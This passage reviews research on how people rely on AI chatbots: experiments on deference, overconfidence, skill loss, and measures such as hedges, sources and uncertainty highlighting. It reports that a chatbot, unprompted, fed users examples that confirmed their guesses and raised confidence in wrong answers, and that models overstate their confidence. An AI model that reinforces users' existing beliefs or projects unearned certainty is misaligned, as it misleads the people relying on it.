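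Batista and Griffiths prove a related result about people who explore an idea with a chatbot. A user has some initial evidence, *d*₀, which makes some hypotheses more probable than others. She picks one according to those probabilities and tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with a new piece of evidence, *d*₁, that is typical of a world in which her hypothesis is true, whether or not it is. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, as if the evidence had come from the real world. Averaged over the hypotheses she might have picked and the replies she might have received, her new probability for any hypothesis *h* is the same as her old one:

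E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

This is because, on average, the chatbot's replies reflect only what she already believed. Yet if she keeps receiving examples that fit the same hypothesis, she becomes more certain of it. A large group of such users would grow more confident without getting closer to the truth. They reason correctly from what they see, except that they assume the chatbot's examples don't depend on what they told it.

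To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increasing by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. In the second and third rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 provided the sequences.

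| Sequences from the chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, the chatbot had much the same effect as when researchers told it to confirm people's guesses. Its examples were valid. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" and then saw 8, 10, 12 had received a correct example of the rule. But most people became more confident in a wrong answer. An accuracy record can't reveal this problem because it measures whether statements are true, not how the model chose them.

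The evidence is stronger for the effect on confidence than for the effect on discovery. The difference in discovery between people who saw examples chosen to fit their guess and people who saw examples chosen to contradict it could be due to chance, and the comparison between random examples and the ordinary chatbot was exploratory. People who saw random examples were also the most likely to leave before giving a final rating. A number puzzle with nothing at stake may be a poor model of how people discuss their health or politics.

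Other people's opinions can also influence a model. When cases in the ChatGPT Health test mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice on borderline cases changed 13.3 percent of the time, compared with 3.3 percent without such a comment. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all of the new advice was still medically acceptable. If a worried patient repeats her husband's reassurance, the chatbot's advice may therefore partly reflect his opinion.

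### When a published figure is enough

A published accuracy figure is a good reason to follow a single answer if:

- the test used questions of the same kind and difficulty as the user's, or the score is so high that the model would be accurate enough even if all its errors fell on questions like hers;
- the testers used the same version of the model;
- she gives the model as much relevant information as the testers did, or the figure comes from people who had to describe the problem themselves and counts the answers they ended up with;
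- the model doesn't know which answer she favours; and
- the model's accuracy on such questions is higher than her own and high enough for what is at stake.

If the woman asks GPT-5-mini which of the two countries has more people, without mentioning her hunch, she comes close to meeting all five. The question is short, she can't leave out anything important, and the model's 98.3 percent accuracy on short factual questions is a reasonable guide to whether its answer is right.

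A patient preparing for surgery has less reason to rely on an equally high accuracy figure. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, 107 of 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about blood-vessel disease and surgery received the top score for agreement with guidelines. But the researchers collected only first replies, in English, during a short period in May 2026. They warn against applying the result to other languages or later versions of the chatbots, and say it doesn't show that patients can safely make decisions from the answers alone.

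## Can reliance that yields right answers still be over-trust?

A user can follow an accurate model, get the right answer and still trust the model more than her evidence supports. If the woman with the Colombia hunch writes "Germany" because a chatbot gave that answer, she is right, and following the chatbot was the better choice if it answers geography questions more accurately than she does. But she may have no good reason to think it is more accurate. Philosophers have long argued about how much reason a layperson needs before believing an expert, and much of the dispute about chatbots is the same argument.

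### The case for following a good source

People constantly have to believe things they haven't worked out for themselves. A patient takes the tablets her doctor prescribes without studying pharmacology, and someone who looks up a population in an atlas doesn't repeat the census. If they tried to redo the reasoning, they would usually reach a worse answer. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for laypeople to settle questions on which experts disagree, because training gives experts such an advantage.

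A model that is right more often than the user has the same claim to be followed. Shaw and Nave accept this in principle, writing that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their own results support the point, because people did better overall with the chatbot in four of the five conditions below, even though it was wrong about half the time. (The Study 1 figure with the chatbot is the average of 71.0 percent when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty.)

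| Condition | Accuracy without the chatbot | Accuracy with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | About 51% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

(In Studies 2 and 3, each participant did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so those figures are less precise.)

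Participants gained because most of them were bad at the puzzles. Alone, they would have missed more than half the puzzles, so the chatbot had more wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. If people in Study 1 had behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right on a share *a* of the puzzles, they would have solved 31.5 + 39.5*a* percent. That is more than they would have solved alone if the chatbot is right on more than 36 percent of the puzzles. With a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, they would have solved about 67 percent. The only group that didn't gain could solve 64 percent alone, which is more than the chatbot could.

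Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the view of Tyler Burge and Richard Foley that a speaker's bare assertion gives a hearer some reason to believe it, even if she has no track record or other evidence of his reliability. Goldman points out that she can easily lose this reason. Someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed may reasonably believe a stranger who is describing the passing traffic, until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold.

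### Right by luck

Now suppose the woman would have written "Germany" just as readily if the chatbot had been guessing. Then she was lucky to have a good chatbot, like someone who reads the right temperature off a working thermometer but would have believed a broken one too. Her right answers don't show that her trust was justified, because she would have got them from this chatbot whether or not she could recognise a bad one. If the company replaced the model with a worse one, or she moved to a subject the model handles badly, she would trust its answers just as much.

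This objection suggests testing whether the user would rely on the model less if its accuracy fell. One can measure this sensitivity by subtracting her reliance on an inaccurate model from her reliance on an accurate one. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who learned the right answers passed this test, while students without feedback didn't.

Shaw and Nave reasoned similarly when they designed Study 3, arguing that if people defer to a chatbot because they think it is accurate, learning of its errors should weaken their deference. It did. When participants received a bonus and feedback, 57.9 percent of consultations with a faulty chatbot ended in surrender, compared with 73.2 percent across all three studies, although the bonus may have contributed to the drop. The researchers emphasise how much surrender remained. But each participant had only six puzzles with the chatbot,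 which was faulty on about three of them. If participants consulted it on about half of the puzzles, as people did overall, they each saw only one or two wrong answers. In many cases counted as surrender, they therefore hadn't yet seen the chatbot make a mistake.

A user can't pass the test without some evidence that accuracy has fallen, so failing it may reflect her circumstances more than her judgment. An atlas reader would fail it too, since she would copy a misprinted population without noticing. She can still reasonably trust the atlas, because reviewers, teachers and rival publishers have reason to catch errors, and an atlas full of them would soon lose its reputation. Her trust responds to accuracy, but through other people and with a delay. Chatbots also have many testers and critics, but these people work on public versions and common kinds of question, so they give little protection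 to a user with an unusual question.

The harm from insensitivity depends on how common bad models are. Suppose the woman is right 70 percent of the time alone, 95 percent of the chatbots she might use are right 90 percent of the time, and the rest are right 40 percent of the time. If she can't tell them apart and follows whichever one she gets, she will be right 87.5 percent of the time. If she could recognise the bad ones at once and keep her own answers when she got one, she would be right 89 percent of the time. Her insensitivity lowers her accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, but following the chatbot is still far better than answering alone.

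If half of the chatbots were bad, following all of them would make her right only 65 percent of the time, which is worse than using no chatbot. Being able to tell the good ones from the bad would raise that to 80 percent. The critics are therefore right that insensitivity is a weakness, but it is probably a minor one for someone who uses one of a few well-tested chatbots for ordinary questions.

### How a novice can judge an expert

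Goldman asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind, because she doesn't have the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can have reasons of a different kind. A patient may not know why a diagnosis is correct, but she can have evidence that her doctor usually has good reasons for his diagnoses.

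He considers five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past record. Novices usually can't judge the arguments themselves. They can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, which is some sign of greater knowledge. A quick and smooth reply is a much weaker sign, since people can learn to speak well without knowing more. It is weaker still for chatbots, which write smoothly whether or not they are right.

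An expert's past record may be a novice's best evidence. Goldman argues that she can use it because some answers become easy to check later, even if she couldn't have judged them when they were given. Most people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who can't repair a car can tell that it starts after the mechanic has fixed it. Such successes are especially convincing when there were many possible answers, because a lucky guess is then unlikely. Chatbot users get this kind of evidence when code runs or a recipe works, but rarely when they ask about history or a medical worry that goes away by itself.

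Many users know a chatbot's record partly or entirely by reputation. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from being widely believed to be one, and explains when other people's opinions are evidence. Let *H* be the claim that a chatbot is reliable, and suppose that a friend, *X*, believes it. A second friend, *Y*, who also believes it, adds to the evidence only if

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false)

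If *Y* would repeat what *X* says just as readily when *X* is wrong, her agreement adds no evidence that *X* is right. Goldman calls *Y* a non-discriminating reflector. Similarly, a thousand people who all repeat one glowing review of a chatbot add no evidence beyond that review. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if they had each used the chatbot for work they could check, though they might all have missed the same kinds of error.

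The source of a reputation also matters. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. An accuracy figure that a company publishes for its own model deserves similar caution.

On this account, a reputation can justify trust if it goes back to people who checked. The user doesn't have to repeat their checks, but she needs some reason to think they happened. "Everyone uses it" is a weak reason, because people may use a chatbot only because others do.

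### Should the expert's word replace one's own reasons?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks deference should go further. According to *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), her Preemption Thesis holds that someone who learns what an authority believes should adopt that belief and let it replace all her own reasons on the question. On this view, the woman should set her hunch aside rather than weigh it against the chatbot's "Germany", and she should have been equally ready to write "Colombia" if the chatbot had said so.

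This applies only to a real authority. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, *Epistemic Authority*, explains that the user must first judge conscientiously that she will do better by believing the authority than by working out the answer herself. She does better if she forms a belief that will survive her own careful reflection. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski 2017) defines conscientiousness as using our faculties as well as we can to get the truth, and argues that surviving such reflection is our only test of a belief. Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS devices as authorities in this sense, so a chatbot could presumably be one.

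The thesis is good advice for someone who can't tell when she is the better judge. Under the decision rule for two options, she loses accuracy every time she lets her hunch override a better source. It can be bad advice for someone who is nearly sure of her answer, with good reason, because her reasons may contain information that the model's answer doesn't.

Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption. In *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), she treats an expert's belief as one more piece of evidence, to be weighed with everything else the layperson knows. If a chatbot told the woman that Germany has eight billion people, she should start to doubt the chatbot. But she can recognise the error only by using what she already knows, which the chatbot's word would have replaced under preemption. *Preemptive Authority* cites both Lackey and Zagzebski among philosophers who share the intuition that an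 obviously false statement is a reason to question an expert's authority, so the dispute is about whether preemption can accommodate that intuition. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, an earlier reply to Zagzebski, Lackey concludes that neither always replacing one's own reasons with an authority's nor always adding the authority's reasons to one's own works as a general policy.

The two views lead to different habits when a user knows a chatbot only by reputation. On Zagzebski's view, the user can rely on a reputation she has judged conscientiously, but if she then sets her own reasons aside on every question, she also sets aside the most common sign that the reputation was wrong. On Lackey's view, the reputation gives the chatbot's answers a lot of weight, and each answer that contradicts something she knows well reduces that weight. A user who follows Lackey will therefore pass the sensitivity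 test more easily. The quiz team that asked to mute its AI system after the system mistook Christ for Willy Wonka acted in line with Lackey's view.

### Letting the expert decide

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) say that you defer to an expert if, whatever decision you face, you would rather base it on the expert's probabilities than on your own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. An older principle required you to adopt the expert's probabilities exactly, which is impossible if the expert might be unsure of her own expertise. A popular revision is too permissive, because it lets you count as deferring to someone you know to be wrong.

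They prove that their definition is equivalent to a condition on estimates. Let *X* be any quantity, such as Germany's population or the payoff from a bet. Then for every threshold *t*,

E[*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*] ≥ *t*

Under this definition, if you learned that the expert's estimate was at or above some threshold, your own would be at or above it too. This is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

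These results are about deferring to an expert on everything, but most deference is limited to a subject. People trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather, for example, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. The researchers extend their definitions to such cases, though some of the equivalences remain unproved there. They show that you can sensibly let an expert make your decisions on a subject even if you wouldn't adopt the expert's probabilities. *Local Trust* gives the example of an adviser who is overconfident but still makes better decisions than you would, whatever the payoffs.

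In an example adapted from Dorst and colleagues, the woman is given 100 statements, half of them true, and has no idea which. A chatbot is certain about 50 of them and is right about all 50. It gives each of the others a 60 percent chance of being true, although only half of them are. For any statement, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true.

If tickets cost 55 cents, she would buy none on her own judgment, while the chatbot would buy 75 for $41.25 and collect $50. If they cost 80 cents, it would buy only the 25 it is certain of and make $5. At any price, she does at least as well by letting it decide, even though it is overconfident.

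Suppose the chatbot now gives 90 percent instead of 60 for the uncertain statements. It still picks the right side 75 percent of the time, compared with her 50 percent. But at 80 cents a ticket, it would now buy 75 tickets for $60 and collect only $50, so she would do better to keep her money.

Both chatbots have the same accuracy record, so users couldn't tell them apart by their reputation for accuracy. Such a reputation can justify taking a chatbot's answer over a guess when those are the only choices and mistakes in either direction are equally bad. It doesn't justify acting on the chatbot's confidence no matter what is at stake. The definition also depends on what the user expects of the expert, not on why she expects it, so someone who believes in a chatbot because of a baseless rumour could meet it perfectly.

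### Confidence that rises faster than accuracy

Users who get more answers right can also become surer than they should be. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and stated the probability that they were right. Some then saw a language model's answer (GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, all from 2024), some saw its answer and stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could revise their answer and confidence.

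Seeing the model's answer, with or without its confidence, raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points. People overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points at the start, and that error grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw its confidence. Adding the confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy over the answer alone, which is unsurprising because all the models tested greatly overestimated their own accuracy.

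People who had been less sure of their answers became both more accurate and more overconfident. Their accuracy rose by 8.6 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 11.9 when they also saw its confidence, while their overestimates grew by 7.0 and 14.1 points. People who had been surer of themselves didn't change in either respect. When the model was less than 90 percent confident, its answers didn't improve accuracy, but people still became more overconfident.

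Shaw and Nave's first study shows a similar pattern. Average confidence was 11.7 points higher with the chatbot, while accuracy was only about 5 points higher. In Study 3, where participants rated each answer separately, they were no less confident when the chatbot had been faulty. But the participants didn't know the researchers had made the chatbot unusually bad. If it had always been accurate, participants in Study 1 would have solved about 71 percent of the puzzles, and their average confidence of 77 would have been only slightly too high.

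Defenders of reliance can also reply that overconfidence is harmless if only the right answer matters. Sun and colleagues agree, but point out that people often invest more in an answer when they are surer of it, and show that the harm from overinvesting can outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Whether it does depends on the numbers. Suppose that someone puts effort *x* into acting on an answer, earns *x* if it is right, and pays *x*²/2 for the effort. She will choose *x* to equal her perceived chance of being right. If her true chance is *p* and she overestimates it by *b*, her expected payoff is

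*p*(*p* + *b*) − (*p* + *b*)²/2 = (*p*² − *b*²)/2

In a separate experiment with similar questions, people without a model were right 66 percent of the time and overestimated their accuracy by 4 points, for a payoff of 0.217. If seeing the model's answer and confidence raised their accuracy by 5.6 points and their overestimate by 7.6 points, the payoff would be 0.250. This calculation treats everyone as average, but it suggests people can become much more overconfident and still get a higher payoff.

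Overconfidence is more dangerous in all-or-nothing decisions. If someone needs to be 95 percent sure that two medicines are safe together before combining them, and feels that sure when she should be only 85 percent sure, she will take a risk she would otherwise have refused. Unlike the charge of luck, this criticism doesn't depend on what she would have done with a worse model. She is wrong about her own accuracy now, even if her answer is right.

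### Losing the skill

People who get right answers from a model may also stop learning how to find them on their own. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform whose owner employs most of the researchers. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen.

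In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31.3 percent for high school students, 9.0 percent for middle school students and close to zero for ten- and eleven-year-olds. In college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

The researchers then looked at questions that the placement test assigned at random. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 percent. A 25 percent fall in the odds would take a student from 60 percent correct to about 53 percent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent.

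Opposite changes with and without supervision are hard to explain unless students were using AI. But the researchers didn't observe AI use directly, and the study times and test results come from different groups of students, so the data can't show that the students who used AI to practise were the ones who later did badly.

Rismanchian and colleagues describe a randomised experiment that provides better evidence of cause and effect. In it, Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. These students did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without GPT-4.

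Experts may lose skills too. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 colonoscopy study as evidence that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it. The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed to the result.

Losing a skill matters only if someone will need it. Suppose relying on a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time lowers the woman's unaided accuracy from 70 to 60 percent, and she has to answer 5 questions in every 100 without it. On average, she loses half a right answer on those 5 and gains 19 on the other 95. Most people would accept that trade, as they did with calculators. A student has much more to lose, because the exam and the next course both require the skill. A doctor needs it when the system is down, and also when the system is working if the hospital expects her to catch its errors.

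Users also need the skill to check the model, because without feedback they can judge its answers only against what they know. As a user loses knowledge, she notices fewer errors, and a model that gets worse can mislead her for longer. Yet the decision rule favors following the model even more strongly, because her own answers have become worse. Each choice to follow the model can therefore be correct while she gradually loses the ability to tell whether following it is still correct.

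Skill loss is still not a form of over-trust. A student who copies from a chatbot may know exactly how accurate it is, and if she is making a mistake, it is about what the homework is for.

### The choice, the policy and the grounds

Defenders of reliance usually judge the woman's single choice to write "Germany". She chose well if the chatbot is more accurate than she is and she has no sign that this question is an exception. That holds even if the answer turns out to be wrong. Accuracy figures for her and the chatbot are enough to settle whether she chose well, provided they apply to her question.

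Critics usually judge her policy, which includes what she would do with other questions and other chatbots. The sensitivity test examines that policy, and her accuracy with one good model isn't enough to evaluate it. But always following the model can be a good policy if bad models are rare, so her insensitivity alone doesn't show that she should change. Her policy matters more to an employer or a regulator than to her on any one occasion, because they have to consider what thousands of users will do if a model gets worse.

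We can also judge over-trust by a user's grounds for relying on a chatbot. Suppose two users follow the same good chatbot on every question. One relies on it because she has used it for a year on problems whose answers she later learned, and the other because she likes the way it writes. Both get the same score, but only the second is over-trusting, because she believes more than her evidence supports.

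People can also have good grounds for trusting a chatbot and still be wrong, like the students who gave up a right answer because feedback had confirmed everything the chatbot had told them until then. An outcome-based measure would classify them as over-reliant, but not the user who likes the chatbot's style.

The term "cognitive surrender" obscures this disagreement. It sounds like a criticism of a person's reasons for trusting the chatbot, but Shaw and Nave measure it by whether she followed a wrong answer. A defender of reliance can therefore accept their data and still deny that the participants were unreasonable. An experiment would have to establish what each participant had reason to expect from the chatbot before she opened it to show that she relied on it unreasonably.

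## What helps reliance follow accuracy?

People are better at telling a model's right answers from its wrong ones when they can see a difference between the two. Feedback, good sources, and warnings that appear mainly on errors all help. A warning that appears on every answer usually changes little or makes people warier of right and wrong answers alike.

Judging any such measure requires knowing how it changes people's acceptance of both wrong and right answers. By the test given earlier for overruling a model, a measure improves accuracy on two-option questions only if the extra share of wrong answers it makes people reject, divided by the extra share of right ones, is above *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy. Suppose a warning makes people reject an additional 20 percent of the wrong answers and an additional 10 percent of the right ones. The warning improves accuracy if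 the model is right 60 percent of the time, but if the model is right 90 percent of the time, it leaves users with 7 fewer right answers per 100 questions.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial in which 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most people also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the questions right. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

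First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent and raised people's accuracy from 63.9 to 72.8 percent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. People without the AI scored 74.2 percent, higher than any group that had it. This isn't surprising, since the AI was wrong half the time and nearly everyone without it searched the web.

In an exploratory analysis, people in the first-person group accepted 89 percent of right answers with a hedge and 92 percent of those without one. They accepted 48 percent of wrong answers with a hedge and 56 percent of those without one. By the same test, adding such a hedge helps only if the model is right less than about 74 percent of the time.

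Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedges probably helped by making people check. Participants reported doing their own web search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones, and a search could show them whether the answer was wrong.

The hedges may also have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group found the right answer 44 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people whose AI never hedged. The first-person group did no worse when the AI was right. If that result holds up, an assistant that sometimes admits doubt is more useful than one would conclude from the 74 percent figure. But people who saw first-person hedges were less inclined to use the system, which gives a company a reason to leave the hedges out.

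### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In the next trial, from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight two-option questions about obscure facts. The model was again right half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
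|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The model's wrong answers were therefore often ones people already found plausible.

Explanations made people accept more of everything. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which few measures manage. Even so, sources alone aren't always the best choice. From the figures in the table, people would do best with sources alone if the model is right less than 57 percent of the time, and with both sources and an explanation if it is right more often than that. With a model that is right 90 percent of the time, they would get about 74 percent of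 the questions right with both, 69 percent with sources alone and 63 percent with a bare answer. (This assumes they would treat a better model the same way. If they simply copied it, they would get 90 percent.)

The sources were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source found the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may be because those who clicked were already more careful.

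Links that nobody opens can also do harm. Several participants wrote that the presence of sources made an answer more credible. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that highly credible sources made people less likely to verify an AI search result. Verifying less is reasonable if the source supports the answer, but a reader who hasn't opened the source doesn't know whether it does.

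Three of the model's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the model answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 70 percent of the self-contradictory answers and 83 percent of the other wrong answers with explanations. The contradictions weren't randomly assigned to questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of that gap. Still, most people accepted an answer they could have refuted with one division. Software that pointed out a contradiction would give readers a reason to doubt that particular answer, which a general warning can't do.

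### Highlighting the doubtful parts

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested highlighting under nearly ideal conditions. Participants were asked which of two cars had more cargo space relative to its length. In the first experiment, 90 people used either a language model or an ordinary search engine. The language model users took about half as long and did as well on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, where the model tended to give the wrong cargo space, only 47 percent of them chose the right car, compared with 93 percent of the search engine users.

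In the second experiment, all 120 participants used a language model. For some, the tool coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. Others also saw more probable measurements in green. On the hard comparison, 26 percent of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53 percent of those who saw only red and 58 percent who saw both colours. The colours made little difference on the easy comparisons, so they weren't just making people warier.

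The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people in the colour groups who began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 out of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on an easy comparison and 15 out of 31 did on the hard one. But the experiment was designed so that the model's errors came with low confidence and the model had the correct measurements when people asked again, and few real systems meet both conditions.

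The benefit disappeared when people saw a model's ordinary estimates of its own uncertainty. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty estimates. The others saw them as a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

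| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays made people more accurate. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The diagram barely changed how often people agreed, but they opened links on 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent and searched the web less. Some may have assumed the diagram meant that someone had already checked the answer.

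Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, because current models often give wrong answers with high confidence. This choice is the most likely reason the two studies' results differ, though their tasks and displays differed too. Colouring answers by confidence can't help people find errors if the model's confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

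### Disclaimers and withheld answers

Chatbot companies often display a standing reminder that the model can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared such a disclaimer with two other measures. One highlighted words the model was unsure of. The other withheld the final answer, so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. In their trial, 400 people answered two law school entrance exam questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

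On the law school questions, when the advice differed from a person's first answer, people followed it this often:

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer withheld | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced people's use of wrong advice by 18 points, and withholding answers reduced it by 19. People also followed less of the right advice, although those drops were small enough to be due to chance. Neither measure reliably improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed, so reporting only the use of wrong advice would make both look more helpful than the full results do.

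The disclaimer did improve that ratio, which is odd because the same sentence appeared under every answer. It may have made people reread the argument. The improvement may also be due to chance, since it barely reached statistical significance, each person answered only two of these questions, and the disclaimer didn't reliably improve the ratio for the jars. None of the three measures clearly changed final accuracy on either task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

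The extra effort also had drawbacks. Withholding the answer made people spend much longer on the advice, and those who saw highlighting rated the model as less accurate and less helpful. On the law school questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about the advice than after they made the right one.

### Verification buttons

Another approach is to let users check an answer with one click. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask a health chatbot a question, and the chatbot replied with false information in either a more or a less conversational style. Some people saw a small warning icon, some could press a button to check the answer, some had to press the button to continue, and some had none of these. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead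 users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button to check, which nearly half did when they had the choice. The group that had to check is the better test of the tool, because people who choose to check may already be more suspicious.

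Every answer in this experiment was false, so the experiment gives only one of the two figures. We can't tell whether the button would have made people trust a true answer more, as a good check should, or whether pressing any button labelled "verify" makes people suspicious. The experiment also measured how credible people found the information, not whether they would act on it.

The icon's failure fits Knor and colleagues' finding that cues to verify information didn't make people more likely to do so. People were more likely to verify information they already doubted. Reminders are therefore least effective for the people who need them most, those who find a wrong answer convincing.

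Knowing more about chatbots may help where reminders don't. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people could search the web while using a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of familiarity with chatbots and AI had about 1.5 times the odds of answering correctly. They did not do reliably worse when it was right. Accuracy was also higher among people who consulted a second AI source, but not among those who opened more ordinary web pages. Neither result shows cause and effect. A second AI is also a weaker check if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

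### Why feedback works, and why users get so little of it

Feedback helps people reject wrong answers and accept right ones. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted far fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones when they were given feedback and a bonus. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it was feedback that made people rely less on an inaccurate chatbot.

Feedback on whether answers were right helps because, unlike hedges and highlighting, it doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of its accuracy. It can also replace both. In an experiment with 5,151 people, *When Should I Trust This?* found that labels showing a chatbot's confidence or its sources slightly changed people's first impressions of an answer, but no longer mattered once people learned whether the answer was right.

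A little feedback goes a long way towards telling a good chatbot from a poor one. If a user learns the truth about ten answers, a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time will get at least nine of them right about 74 percent of the time. One that is right 60 percent of the time will do that well only 5 percent of the time. (Finding out whether a good chatbot is wrong once in a hundred answers or once in a thousand takes far more.)

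In ordinary use, though, nobody marks the answers right or wrong, and people who accept an error don't usually look for it afterwards. In the first car experiment, nobody asked the language model again after getting a wrong answer from it. Many of the model's users had just been misled on the last comparison, but as a group they rated its reliability as highly as the other participants rated the search engine's.

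The feedback people get is also a biased sample, because it comes from tasks where errors show. A programmer may learn how reliable a chatbot's code is without learning anything about the reliability of its medical advice. Companies could partly correct for this by publishing how often a model is right on particular kinds of question, as long as the tests resemble what people ask. An assistant could also remind a user to compare its estimate with what happened, for example after she gets a builder's quote. Neither approach has been tested in a trial of the kind described here.

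### What an assistant should do

First, an assistant's stated confidence should match its accuracy and be lower on its wrong answers than on its right ones. Suppose the woman with the Colombia hunch asks a chatbot 100 questions. It gets 90 right and marks 20 answers as doubtful. If those 20 include eight of its ten errors, she can find the eight by looking up 20 answers. If it had marked 20 at random, she would find two errors on average by looking them up.

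The wording of a confidence estimate also matters. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or how much of it came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. "About one in five answers like this is wrong" would be harder to misread than "80 percent confidence".

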